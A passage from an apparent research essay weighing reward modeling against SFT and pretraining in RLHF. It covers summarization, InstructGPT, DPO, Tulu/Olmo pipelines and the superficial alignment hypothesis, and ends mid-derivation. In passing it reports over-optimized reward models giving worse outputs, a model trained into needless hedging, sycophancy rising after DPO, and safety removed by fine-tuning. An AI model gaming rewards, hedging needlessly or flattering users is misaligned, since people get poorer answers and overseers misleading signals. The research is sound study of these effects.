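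Length can explain some of the RLHF policies' lead over SFT. The RLHF policies wrote longer summaries, and judges tend to like longer summaries because they cover more. On news articles this tendency was so strong that copying an article's first three sentences scored 6.23, higher than any of the models or the news sites' own highlights. Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much each model's score rose with length. At the rates they found for the two larger models, the RLHF policy's extra 48 characters would account for 0.2 to 0.4 points of its 0.84-point lead over SFT. On Reddit posts, they attributed about a third of the gap between the larger RLHF and SFT models to length. With length held equal, labelers still preferred the RLHF policy's summaries to the Reddit authors' own about 65% of the time.

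A more serious problem is that the SFT models learned from mediocre summaries, whatever Reddit users had typed at the end of a post, whereas the comparisons came from paid labelers whom the researchers had screened, coached and corrected over thousands of hours. The fair test would have been to pay the same labelers to spend the same time writing excellent summaries, and then to train an SFT model on those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say it would have been too expensive. So some of RLHF's lead may come from careful human work rather than from comparisons in particular. LIMA's results with a thousand carefully chosen demonstrations make this more plausible.

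### What the comparisons taught the reward model

One test of the reward model's contribution depends less on the quality of the final summaries. An SFT model gives every summary a probability, which can serve as a score. If imitation had taught the model what makes a summary good, people should usually prefer the summary with the higher probability. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often the SFT model's probabilities, the reward model's scores and a second labeler each agreed with a labeler's choice. Random guessing would match the labeler's choice 50% of the time. The figures are for the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT and reward models.

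| Source of both summaries | SFT model's probability | Reward model's score | Second labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-billion SFT model | 61.9% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7-billion SFT model | 54.3% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7-billion RLHF policy | 47.3% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

The reward model was initialized from the SFT model, so any ability it had beyond the SFT model's came from training on the comparisons. It predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler did. The SFT model's probabilities helped somewhat in ranking a small model's summaries but didn't help in ranking the RLHF policy's. This makes sense if probability mostly measures how typical a summary is, since the most typical of several fluent, on-topic summaries may not be the best.

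The comparison puts the SFT model at a slight disadvantage, because every additional token lowers the probability it assigns to a text. It gave the shorter summary the higher probability about 70% of the time, while labelers slightly preferred the longer one. Correcting for length would probably narrow the 15-point gap, but it seems unlikely to close it.

Other tests measured how the reward model responded to changes in content rather than style. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped who did what in a summary, that model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

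The reward model also learned some biases. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the edited version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about 76% of the time. The smaller reward model usually gave a summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added to the end, even for posts from a forum where people confess embarrassing mistakes rather than ask for advice. Most of the training posts came from relationship forums, where posts commonly end with that question.

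Both the labels and the pretrained network contributed to the reward model's accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%. At those rates, going from the fewest comparisons to the most would add about 3%, and going from the smallest model to the largest would add about 11%. So even if the reward model accounts for much of the summaries' quality, some of its contribution comes from pretraining.

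The reward model was also reliable only up to a point. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of it, varying the KL penalty, and asked labelers to judge the results. A little optimization made the summaries better. With more, labelers liked the summaries less and less while the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually its predictions ran opposite to people's preferences. Optimizing ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, started making summaries worse sooner and never reached the same quality. The learned reward was therefore a better training target than ROUGE, but optimizing it too far still produced worse results, much as DeepMind had seen with video games in 2017.

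### Dividing InstructGPT's gain between its stages

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to nearly every kind of request. Labelers preferred it to GPT-3 85% of the time, but that figure combines the effects of SFT and RLHF. Comparing it with the SFT model of the same size isolates the reward model's contribution, and labelers preferred InstructGPT in 73.4% of those comparisons.

The Bradley-Terry formula can roughly divide the gain between SFT and the reward-model stage. On its scale, an 85% preference over GPT-3 is a lead of 1.7 points, and a 73.4% preference over the SFT model is a lead of 1.0. That leaves 0.7 points for SFT, so the reward-model stage would account for nearly three-fifths of the improvement over GPT-3.

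The numbers are not fully consistent. InstructGPT's 71% win rate against the prompted GPT-3 is a lead of only 0.9 in log-odds, which would make the prompted GPT-3 slightly better than the SFT model. But Ouyang and colleagues ranked the SFT model higher. The discrepancy is within the margins of error, and a formula that gives each model a single score may be too simple. Either way, the SFT model was not far ahead of the prompted GPT-3, so most of InstructGPT's advantage over a well-prompted base model came after SFT.

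The SFT baseline had already benefited to some extent from the reward model. Its ability to predict unseen demonstrations peaked after one pass through the data, but Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes because its reward-model score and human ratings kept rising. They also used the reward-model score to choose the final version. The 73.4% may therefore understate what the comparisons contributed.

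InstructGPT, however, had the benefit of more human work than the model trained only on demonstrations. Its labelers ranked responses as well as writing demonstrations, and nobody tested what would have happened if they had spent all that time on demonstrations. The kind of demonstration also matters. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and both resulting models did worse than the one trained on their labelers' 13,000 demonstrations. A still better set of demonstrations might therefore have closed some of the gap with RLHF.

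Ouyang and colleagues also suspect that the reward model taught InstructGPT to hedge. Labelers had instructions to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model probably learned to reward hedging in general. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several factors, such as the density of the cannonball, before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated. This was still better than GPT-3's answer, which was that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. Hedging like this counts as a success in preference rates whenever labelers like it.

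InstructGPT improved on some measures that depend less on taste. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarization, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. That drop includes the effect of SFT, however.

### How a reward model can help without adding information

Information theory gives a reason to doubt that a separate reward model should help at all. All of the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from their comparisons, which direct preference training also uses. Under the data-processing inequality, processing data can lose information but can't create any, and training a reward model is a kind of processing. The policy's new samples don't add any human judgment either, because the reward model scores them.

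Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, turned this argument into a theorem. DPO uses an implicit reward model instead of training a separate one. It scores a response by the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, and it adjusts the policy until those scores predict people's choices. Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO end up with the same policy if the separate reward model can represent exactly the same scoring functions as DPO's implicit one and both methods find the best possible solution. Under those conditions, training a separate reward model gains nothing.

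They then tested this, and training through a reward model did help. They used the same Reddit summarization task with Pythia, a series of small open models, and GPT-4o as the judge. One policy learned from human comparisons by ordinary DPO. For the other, they trained a reward model on those comparisons, used it to score 25 summaries of each post written by the SFT model, and ran DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. Both policies started from the same SFT model and trained for the same number of steps with the same settings. The win rate of the policy trained through the reward model was about 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly the same when they used less human data. Repeating the procedure on a policy already trained with ordinary DPO improved it further without new human judgments.

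This design avoids several weaknesses of the earlier experiments. Both methods used the same training algorithm and the same human data, so neither benefited from extra labeling. Swamy and colleagues also checked that the result did not depend only on GPT-4o's judgments by measuring how well each policy fit the human comparisons, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The policies trained through a reward model did better on that measure too.

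Several explanations for the gap failed when the researchers tested them. One was that fresh samples help simply by giving the training algorithm more data, but nearly tripling the number of prompts brought almost no improvement. Another was that reward models do better because they can learn from a wide variety of text, including text unlike the policy's own. But when the researchers replaced the human data with a narrow set of comparisons, all between samples from the SFT model, the reward model could still improve a policy that had already been through DPO.

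They did find that the separate reward model predicted held-out comparisons more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, even though both came from the same starting network and data. It was also better at picking the best of *n* samples. This advantage itself needs explaining, because it's not obvious why a network should learn preferences better when it outputs one score for a whole response than when it outputs a probability for each token.

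They answer that checking is simpler than producing, and they illustrate the difference with a maze. To judge a finished route, you only need to know that it should reach the goal without going through a wall, which you can learn from a modest number of examples. Walking the maze requires knowing which way to turn in every cell, and learning that from comparisons would take examples covering the whole maze. Writing a summary is like walking the maze. Each time a language model picks a token, it needs to estimate how good the finished summary could be if it continues from there, while a reward model only has to judge the finished summary.

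On this account, the comparisons are enough to learn a simple verifier but not enough to learn a complicated generator directly. Reinforcement learning then computes the policy that the verifier implies. DPO has to search through every policy the network could represent, while RLHF considers only policies that are optimal for some fairly simple reward. RLHF adds no information to the comparisons, but it makes better use of them because it has fewer policies to choose from. Leike and colleagues made a similar assumption in 2018, that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior.

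### Removing the gap between checking and producing

If the explanation is right, the reward model's advantage should disappear on tasks where checking an output is no easier than producing one. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks.

In the first experiment, the models had to summarize each post in two words. A summary that short involves so few decisions that writing one should be about as simple as judging one. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons because no human ones existed for this task. Another round of training with a reward model now improved the DPO policy by only about 1%.

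The second task made judging harder instead. The researchers replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many of a summary's words also occur, in the same order, in the Reddit author's own summary. To score summaries this way, a reward model would have to predict what each author wrote, and a model that could do that could also generate the summary. Training through a reward model gave no improvement, even though a second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, which shows that improvement was possible.

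Both results matched the theory's predictions, and correctly predicting a failure counts in its favor. But neither result is decisive. Among 25 two-word summaries of a post, many will be duplicates or nearly so, which leaves a reward model little to choose from, however hard judging is compared with writing. In the second test, the reward model may just have been inaccurate, because nobody can tell from a post alone which words its author happened to use. Any theory on which the benefit depends on an accurate reward model would predict the same failure.

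The evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them is also mixed. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best sample almost as well as one of the same size, and that a much larger one did no better. Using different models and a different measure, Stiennon and colleagues had found that accuracy rose steadily with size. Swamy and colleagues describe their conclusion as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, and concede that other factors probably contribute.

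Their experiments also help show whether the fresh samples matter more than the reward model. In one test, they had a DPO-trained policy write several summaries and used DPO's own implicit reward to choose among them. The chosen summaries were better than the policy's usual ones, so sampling and selecting helps even without a separate reward model. But a separate reward model chose significantly better summaries from the same samples. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that best-of-*n* sampling and PPO gave summaries of similar quality when they reached the same average reward. It seems that a model needs fresh samples to benefit from a reward model, and that how much it benefits depends more on the reward model's accuracy than on the particular algorithm.

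This evidence all comes from one task and fairly small models. Swamy and colleagues cite several comparisons by other groups in which methods that use fresh samples also beat DPO trained on fixed data. They predict, but do not test, that the difference will be larger for long conversations and for agents that have to plan, where a generator has many more decisions to make and the result may still be easy to check.

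### Preference training in open pipelines

Developers of commercial models rarely publish scores for each stage of training, but some open projects do. *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025) describe pipelines from the Allen Institute for AI with three stages after pretraining: SFT, then DPO on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, mostly with rewards from programs that check the answers. The table gives scores after each stage on two benchmarks. MATH consists of competition problems with definite answers, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answer to that of a fixed competing model, corrected for length.

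| Model | MATH: SFT | MATH: DPO | MATH: final | AlpacaEval: SFT | AlpacaEval: DPO | AlpacaEval: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

These SFT baselines are not weak in the way Stiennon and colleagues' was. Tulu 3's used more than 900,000 prompts, which the team refined over several rounds of testing. Preference training still added at least 20 points on AlpacaEval in every case, and between 8 and 15 points on MATH, where a pleasant style does not raise the score.

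An average over many benchmarks can hide how much of a gain comes from style. DPO raised Tulu 3 8B's average over twelve benchmarks from 60.6 to 64.7, and the 70B model's from 72.6 to 76.2. AlpacaEval accounts for 43% of the 8B model's gain and 54% of the 70B model's. DPO also lowered the 8B model's safety score from 93.1 to 87.2 and its score on one coding benchmark by about two points.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that Olmo 3 Instruct starts from the SFT version of Olmo 3 Think, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, rather than from the base model. Instruct's own SFT data leaves the reasoning out. This makes its MATH gains harder to interpret. The 7B Think model scored 57.6% after SFT on the 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics contest. The Instruct model scored 7.2% after its SFT, 20.4% after DPO and 32.5% at the end. So at least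 some of what DPO appears to add may be an ability that the network had already learned by imitation, and that a later round of imitation had suppressed.

The Olmo team also compared imitation with preference training on the same answers. They collected answers to the same prompts from Qwen3 32B, a strong model, and Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker one. After SFT, their 7B Think model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. When they trained it further to imitate the strong model's answers, its average fell to 64.5, and it got worse on all ten. When they used DPO to make it favor the strong model's answers over the weak model's, its average rose to 72.9, and it improved on seven of the ten.

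The good answers were identical in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the contrast with the bad ones. This is probably the clearest evidence that comparisons can teach a model something that imitating the same material can't. The model might still have learned more by imitating a better teacher, since the Olmo team suspects that Qwen3 32B's answers were worse than those the model had already learned from in an SFT stage with about 2.3 million examples. The results also supported the team's plan to do DPO before reinforcement learning. On the same ten benchmarks, the model scored 71.9 when reinforcement learning came straight after SFT and 74.1 when DPO came in between, though these figures come from single runs.

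These results only partly support the original bet on reward modeling. They support the idea that learning from better and worse outputs adds something to imitation, but the Olmo experiment used no human labels and no separate reward model. The team assumed, without comparing the two answers to each prompt, that the one from a model with 32 billion parameters would usually be better than the one from a model with 0.6 billion. The Tulu team also used synthetic preference data, and chose DPO over PPO with a reward model largely because it was simpler and cheaper. They did not show that a reward model would have added nothing, and the results of Swamy and colleagues suggest that it might have added something.

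Olmo 3's last training stage still uses a learned judge. When the team used reinforcement learning only on checkable instructions, such as limits on length or format, the model got better at following them, but its AlpacaEval score fell. Mixing in other tasks, including open-ended chat, prevented this. Since no program can check whether a chat response is good, a language model scored each one between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues invented the reward model to do this job. The Olmo team got its scores by giving Qwen3 32B a written prompt rather than by training a judge on human comparisons.

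## The view that each stage does a different job

A model can have all the information it needs to answer a question and still get it wrong. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the pretraining cutoff of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They put a description of the relevant event in the prompt, so the model only had to read the answer. The base model was right 49% of the time. A version fine-tuned on multi-step questions, none about recent news, was right 86% of the time.

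In this test, the prompt supplied the facts and the fine-tuning made the model use them, so it would be odd to ask which contributed more. On the view that the stages of RLHF do different jobs, pretraining usually has a role like the prompt's. It makes good performance possible, and later training makes that performance easy to reach.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tulu 3, calls this elicitation. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 post on his blog Interconnects, he describes post-training as "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model." His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average score on a set of benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between two versions, although its developers left most of the pretraining unchanged. However, his definition of post-training includes the high-quality text that developers use at the end of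 pretraining, which other people would count as part of pretraining.

Lambert thinks the superficial alignment hypothesis gets some important intuitions right for the wrong reasons. He agrees that the base model has most of the potential, but he doesn't agree that a thousand examples can bring it all out. He points out that Meta wouldn't train its Llama chat models on LIMA's dataset alone.

### Format improves before accuracy does

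Raghavendra and colleagues tested how quickly fine-tuning stops helping. They trained base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples of math, coding, instruction following and multihop questions, which require combining two facts. (One such question asks for the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023.) On every task, accuracy rose approximately as a power law:

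accuracy = a × D^(1/b)

Here D is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The formula gives an accuracy of 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with the full 7,500. Fine-tuning therefore kept improving accuracy beyond 1,000 examples. The hypothesis would suggest otherwise if "sufficiently" tuned means as good as the model can get.

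The returns diminish quickly. Ten times as many examples multiplies this model's math accuracy by about 1.35 and its coding accuracy by only 1.10. The power law must also stop holding by around 280,000 examples, because beyond that it would put math accuracy above 100%.

The fitted curves also show that results depend heavily on the base model. Llama 2 7B reaches about 22% with 7,500 math examples, less than Llama 3 8B reaches with 100. Better pretraining made the same fine-tuning data far more useful, much as one would expect if the stages multiply each other's effects.

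To find out what the extra examples taught, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the mistakes in the models' wrong answers. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. This supports a distinction between learning how an answer should look and learning to get it right. They also report that the total number of mistakes tracked reasoning errors more closely than formatting errors, but this is weak evidence because they compared only a few versions of each model. They also classified only wrong answers, most of which probably contain faulty reasoning, so total mistakes and reasoning errors would fall together almost automatically.

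Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged their answers to those problems using LIMA's own judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24%. The judge did better on multihop questions, where it favored the more accurate copy by 57% to 20%. Much of the evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from judges' preferences, and a judge that can be this wrong about math is a poor guide to whether a model has reached its potential.

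Fine-tuning also taught the models some new facts. Training on the news events raised the base model's accuracy on multihop questions about them from 12% to 37%. For the copy that had already learned to answer multihop questions, accuracy rose from 27% to 55%. So a model doesn't learn all its knowledge in pretraining, though LIMA claims only that it does so "almost entirely." These experiments show that imitation can teach more than a format, but none of them involved RLHF, so they don't show what a reward model adds.

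### Changing only the output layer

Another way to test whether alignment is superficial is to allow only a superficial change and measure how much of alignment it can reproduce. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) retrained only a base model's output layer, which produces the scores for possible next tokens. A new output layer can make the model favor different words, but it can't change how the earlier layers combine information from the text. They trained the new layer to make the base model's predictions match the aligned model's as closely as possible.

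The models used were Llama 2 and its chat version. The table's first two rows give the share of good answers, and the last two give the share of bad ones.

| Test | 7B: base | 7B: new output layer | 7B: chat | 13B: base | 13B: new output layer | 13B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
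| Harmful requests, worst possible rating | 66% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Toxic output | 77% | 0% | 0% | 85% | 0% | 0% |

The new output layer alone removed all the toxic and harmful answers. On average it recovered 78% of the chat models' improvement on TruthfulQA and 58% on GSM8K. It did worse on math with other model families, recovering about a quarter of the improvement for Mistral and under two-fifths for Qwen. The safety and TruthfulQA tests had only 100 questions each, so small differences, such as 66% versus 68%, don't mean much.

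One GSM8K problem shows what changing the output layer could and couldn't do. Someone buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With a new output layer, it began with "To find the total cost," and correctly calculated the cost of each item as $204, $160 and $330, but gave the total as $894. The chat model got the right total, $694. The change in style considerably improved the base model's reasoning by leading it to work through the steps, but didn't fix its addition.

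Although safety needed only a shallow change, a base model can still be far from safe, and fine-tuning can make it less so. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B base model on LIMA's data, the share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating rose from 66% to 84%, presumably because the model had learned to answer requests without learning to refuse many of them. Shallow changes can also be easy to undo. Fine-tuning the 7B chat model on a dataset designed to change its identity raised the share from 0% to 96%. Adding a simple linear correction they had extracted from the original chat model lowered it to 8%.

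Chen and colleagues conclude that much of alignment is superficial but that some of it goes deeper. Their experiment is good evidence of where the network changed, but much weaker evidence that the deeper changes created new abilities. Later training might have altered the earlier layers so that the model made better use of arithmetic it had already learned.

### When an ability counts as new

Lambert accepts that Raghavendra and colleagues showed that post-training can teach new skills, but he argues that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. His example is a math dataset on which models kept improving with up to 14.3 million examples, though most of the improvement came early. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems later achieved much better results. He takes this as support for elicitation, since a few thousand problems seem too few to teach mathematics from scratch.

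The model gets more training than the number of problems suggests, though, because in reinforcement learning it can attempt each problem many times and learn from every attempt. Lambert also says it is often safer to assume that a model has seen a skill in pretraining. That may be sensible advice for engineers, but the assumption makes the theory difficult to refute. He limits the theory's scope in the November 2026 edition of his textbook, the RLHF Book. As developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, he expects the theory to be correct only for lighter post-training, such as specializing an existing model, and not for the most compute-intensive models.

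Li and Liu (2026) state the distinction more clearly in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They define a model's "accessible support" as the behaviors it can practically produce within a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes some of those behaviors more reliable, and creation adds new ones. Like Lake and colleagues' requirement that a prompt work consistently, the limited budget keeps the definition from counting every text a model could conceivably write.

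People who hold this view distinguish four cases. A model may already produce a behavior regularly, as with much of format and style, so that training only has to stabilize it. It may produce the behavior rarely, perhaps once in hundreds of attempts. It may be able to reach the behavior only through a series of unlikely steps, as in a long proof or a task that requires tools. Or it may be unable to produce the behavior without new information or a different kind of training. Making a rare success common can greatly raise a benchmark score without giving the model a new ability, so a higher score doesn't establish that training created one.

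By this definition, SFT can create behaviors when it imitates solutions found by a stronger model, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model may only elicit existing ones by changing how often they occur. Li and Liu also warn that comparing reinforcement learning with SFT on weak demonstrations confuses the effect of the reward with the effect of having better outputs to learn from. The Reddit summarization experiments had this problem. But accessible support has no standard measure, so the definition can't be used to measure how much easier each stage makes a task.

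### Measuring a task by the shortest program that solves it

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Tomás Vergara-Browne and colleagues, offers such a measure. A task, in their framework, is a distribution of inputs together with a rule for scoring outputs, and a program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of task T at a target score δ is

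C(T, δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

Suppose the task is to solve 90% of a set of grade-school word problems. A program without a language model would need to contain everything required to read English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, in which the program can use a model's weights, θ, without counting them toward its length:

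C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T, given θ

The difference between the two is the amount of information the model contains about the task at that level of performance:

I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, with a pretrained model available, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a long one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cutoff for "short," so they plot the best score they can get against program length instead.

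Vergara-Browne and colleagues can only find upper bounds on these lengths. If someone writes a 5,000-bit program that scores 70%, the complexity at 70% is at most 5,000 bits, but a shorter one might exist. No general procedure can rule this out. Task complexity includes as a special case Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, and no algorithm can compute that for every string. Estimating a task's complexity without a pretrained model is harder still, so they can't calculate the difference between the complexity with and without one either.

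In their experiments, a program is a Python script plus any data it needs. Standard software libraries don't count toward its length. They built programs of three kinds, each based on a familiar argument that adapting a model is superficial:

- Data programs contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering. LIMA's argument from a small number of examples belongs here.
- Parameter programs contain the trained weights of an adapter, a small addition to the network, and leave the original weights alone.
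- Prompt programs also leave the weights alone, and contain a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, as in URIAL.

The programs store examples and prompts compressed by the language model itself. Text takes very few bits if the model predicts it well, and more if it doesn't. This is appropriate because the length should reflect only information the model doesn't already have.

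Prompt programs tended to give the best scores at the shortest lengths, data programs at medium lengths and parameter programs at the longest. The three arguments for the hypothesis are therefore compatible and amount to different ways of looking for a short program.

### How short the programs were

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested the pretrained versions of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, which scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. If this was a prompt program, as most of the shortest ones were, the script took 3,704 bits, leaving about 82 bytes for the compressed prompt. On English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 22.6 to 34.4.

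They then compared models with random weights, pretrained models and post-trained models. The table shows the results for Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas.

| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Best score reached from random weights | 1.1% | 26.6% |
| Best score reached from the pretrained model | 67.6% | 68.5% |
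| Program length needed for the pretrained model's best score | 5 million bits | 25 million bits |
| Length beyond which a longer program hardly helps the post-trained model | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits |

Without pretraining, none of the programs tested could solve more than about one math problem in a hundred. With it, the model could solve two-thirds, but only with a program of around 600 kilobytes. After post-training, programs longer than about one kilobyte added little. Pretraining greatly raised the reachable score, and post-training cut the required program length by a factor of several hundred, so the two effects are measured in different units.

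Post-training put the information in those longer programs, or something equally useful, into the weights, which don't count toward the program's length. Olmo 3's post-training data amounted to about 180 gigabytes, far more than any of these programs, but it covered many tasks, and the experiment measures them one at a time. The first stage of pretraining used much more data, roughly 24 terabytes.

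The two stages' jobs overlap somewhat. Post-training also raised the best score that SmolLM3 reached, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. The 24-point gap on GSM8K suggests that later training can extend what a model can reach in practice. The researchers tried only a few kinds of program, so a better one might have got the pretrained model to 82.8%, but 24 points is a lot to attribute to an incomplete search.

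SmolLM3 also shows how loose an upper bound can be. The pretrained version reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is about the size of the whole model, so the program presumably contained a full set of fine-tuned weights. But the training data for this task compresses to around 30 million bits. A program could include the data and repeat the fine-tuning, which should produce the same weights with less than a thousandth of the length. The finding that pretrained models sometimes need gigabytes of adaptation therefore deserves less weight than the finding that a few hundred bytes can do so much.

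### Replies to the earlier criticisms

Task complexity can reconcile some of the conflicting results. Raghavendra and colleagues objected that a few examples don't get a model to its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis needs a target score, and that some tasks may require arbitrarily large amounts of information to reach very high scores. They got Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, and their largest programs didn't do much better.

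That program is more than 250 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%, but it scored only about six points higher. Raghavendra and colleagues found the same pattern when they added examples. A little data produced a large improvement, and progress was slow after that. The two groups disagree less about the facts than about whether "sufficient" means good or as good as possible.

They reply to Chen and colleagues that retraining the output layer is a bad way to find a short program. When they tried it on Olmo 3 7B, the programs were long and scored low compared with their own. An output layer has an enormous number of weights, and a much smaller change elsewhere in the network can have a larger effect. They also see no reason to call knowledge superficial only if a single linear layer can extract it.

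The criticism of the definition is fair, but the two groups measure different things. A change can be short to describe and still affect how every layer of the network processes a problem. Such a change is superficial by Vergara-Browne and colleagues' standard but deep by Chen and colleagues' standard. The second standard may matter more to someone who wants to know whether a model's behavior will survive further fine-tuning.

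### What the measurements can't attribute to reward modeling

Some of the drop in program length may come from earlier training on the test tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the post-training of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. A model already trained on a task won't need many more examples of it. To separate out this effect, they ran the same comparison on translation and on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, but the scores and lengths they discuss in detail come from GSM8K and IFEval.

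The pretrained and post-trained versions also differ by a middle stage of training, as well as by post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use "pretrained" for the model at the end of the first stage. Developers then trained it further on selected data and longer texts, using 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3 and 150 billion for Olmo 3, before post-training each model on about 40 billion. This middle stage uses methods similar to those of pretraining, and it probably produced some of the improvement that Vergara-Browne and colleagues credit to post-training.

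The experiment uses only tasks whose answers a program can score. This was a choice, since the theory's definition allows any scoring rule, including the ratings of human judges. The experiment therefore includes nothing like deciding what to put in a summary, how to respond to someone who is upset or whether to contradict a user, which are the cases people invented reward models for.

The comparison also treats post-training as a single step, and Olmo 3's post-training included no reward model trained on human comparisons. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO stage used 125,000 pairs that favor the stronger model's answer, 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The paper also reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and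 stayed high after reinforcement learning. A math benchmark would not measure this kind of change, which preference training can cause whether or not anyone intends it.

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) does separate demonstrations from preferences. It tested how best to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT on demonstrations and training on preferences, using up to 20,000 examples on summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and math. With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more, it was usually better to increase the share of preference examples as the total grew. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

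Skipping SFT worked badly, especially for math. The researchers read 50 answers and found that the base model often gave just a number or a phrase, with no working. DPO alone, even with 10,000 comparisons, got it to show some steps but hardly improved its accuracy. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT first improved performance by 15 to 20%. The researchers suggest that DPO, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point, has trouble teaching a format that the base model rarely uses. In a summary of this work, Raghavendra explains that a little SFT teaches the model to reason in steps, after which the weaker signal from preferences can improve its accuracy instead of its style.

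This is some of the best evidence that the later stages differ from each other as well as from pretraining, because each depends on what the previous one did. The researchers used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and assumed that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. In their own synthetic math data, a comparison cost about half as much as a demonstration, which would favor comparisons further. They used DPO and a similar method, neither of which uses a separate reward model, so the gains show the value of preference data but not of learning a reward from it.

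## What the KL penalty shows about the pretrained model's share

RLHF usually penalizes the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Training without the penalty has sometimes produced a model that gives the same useless reply to many different questions. People who think pretraining contributed more than reward modeling can cite this as evidence. If a policy is only good when it stays near a model trained without any reward, the reward is presumably making small corrections to a model that was already good.

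The mathematics of the KL penalty supports part of this argument, because the optimal policy is a reweighted version of the reference model. But the reweighting can be slight or overwhelming, depending on how large the differences in reward are relative to the penalty coefficient.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability of writing response y, π(y) the policy's probability of writing it, and r(y) its reward. RLHF tries to maximize

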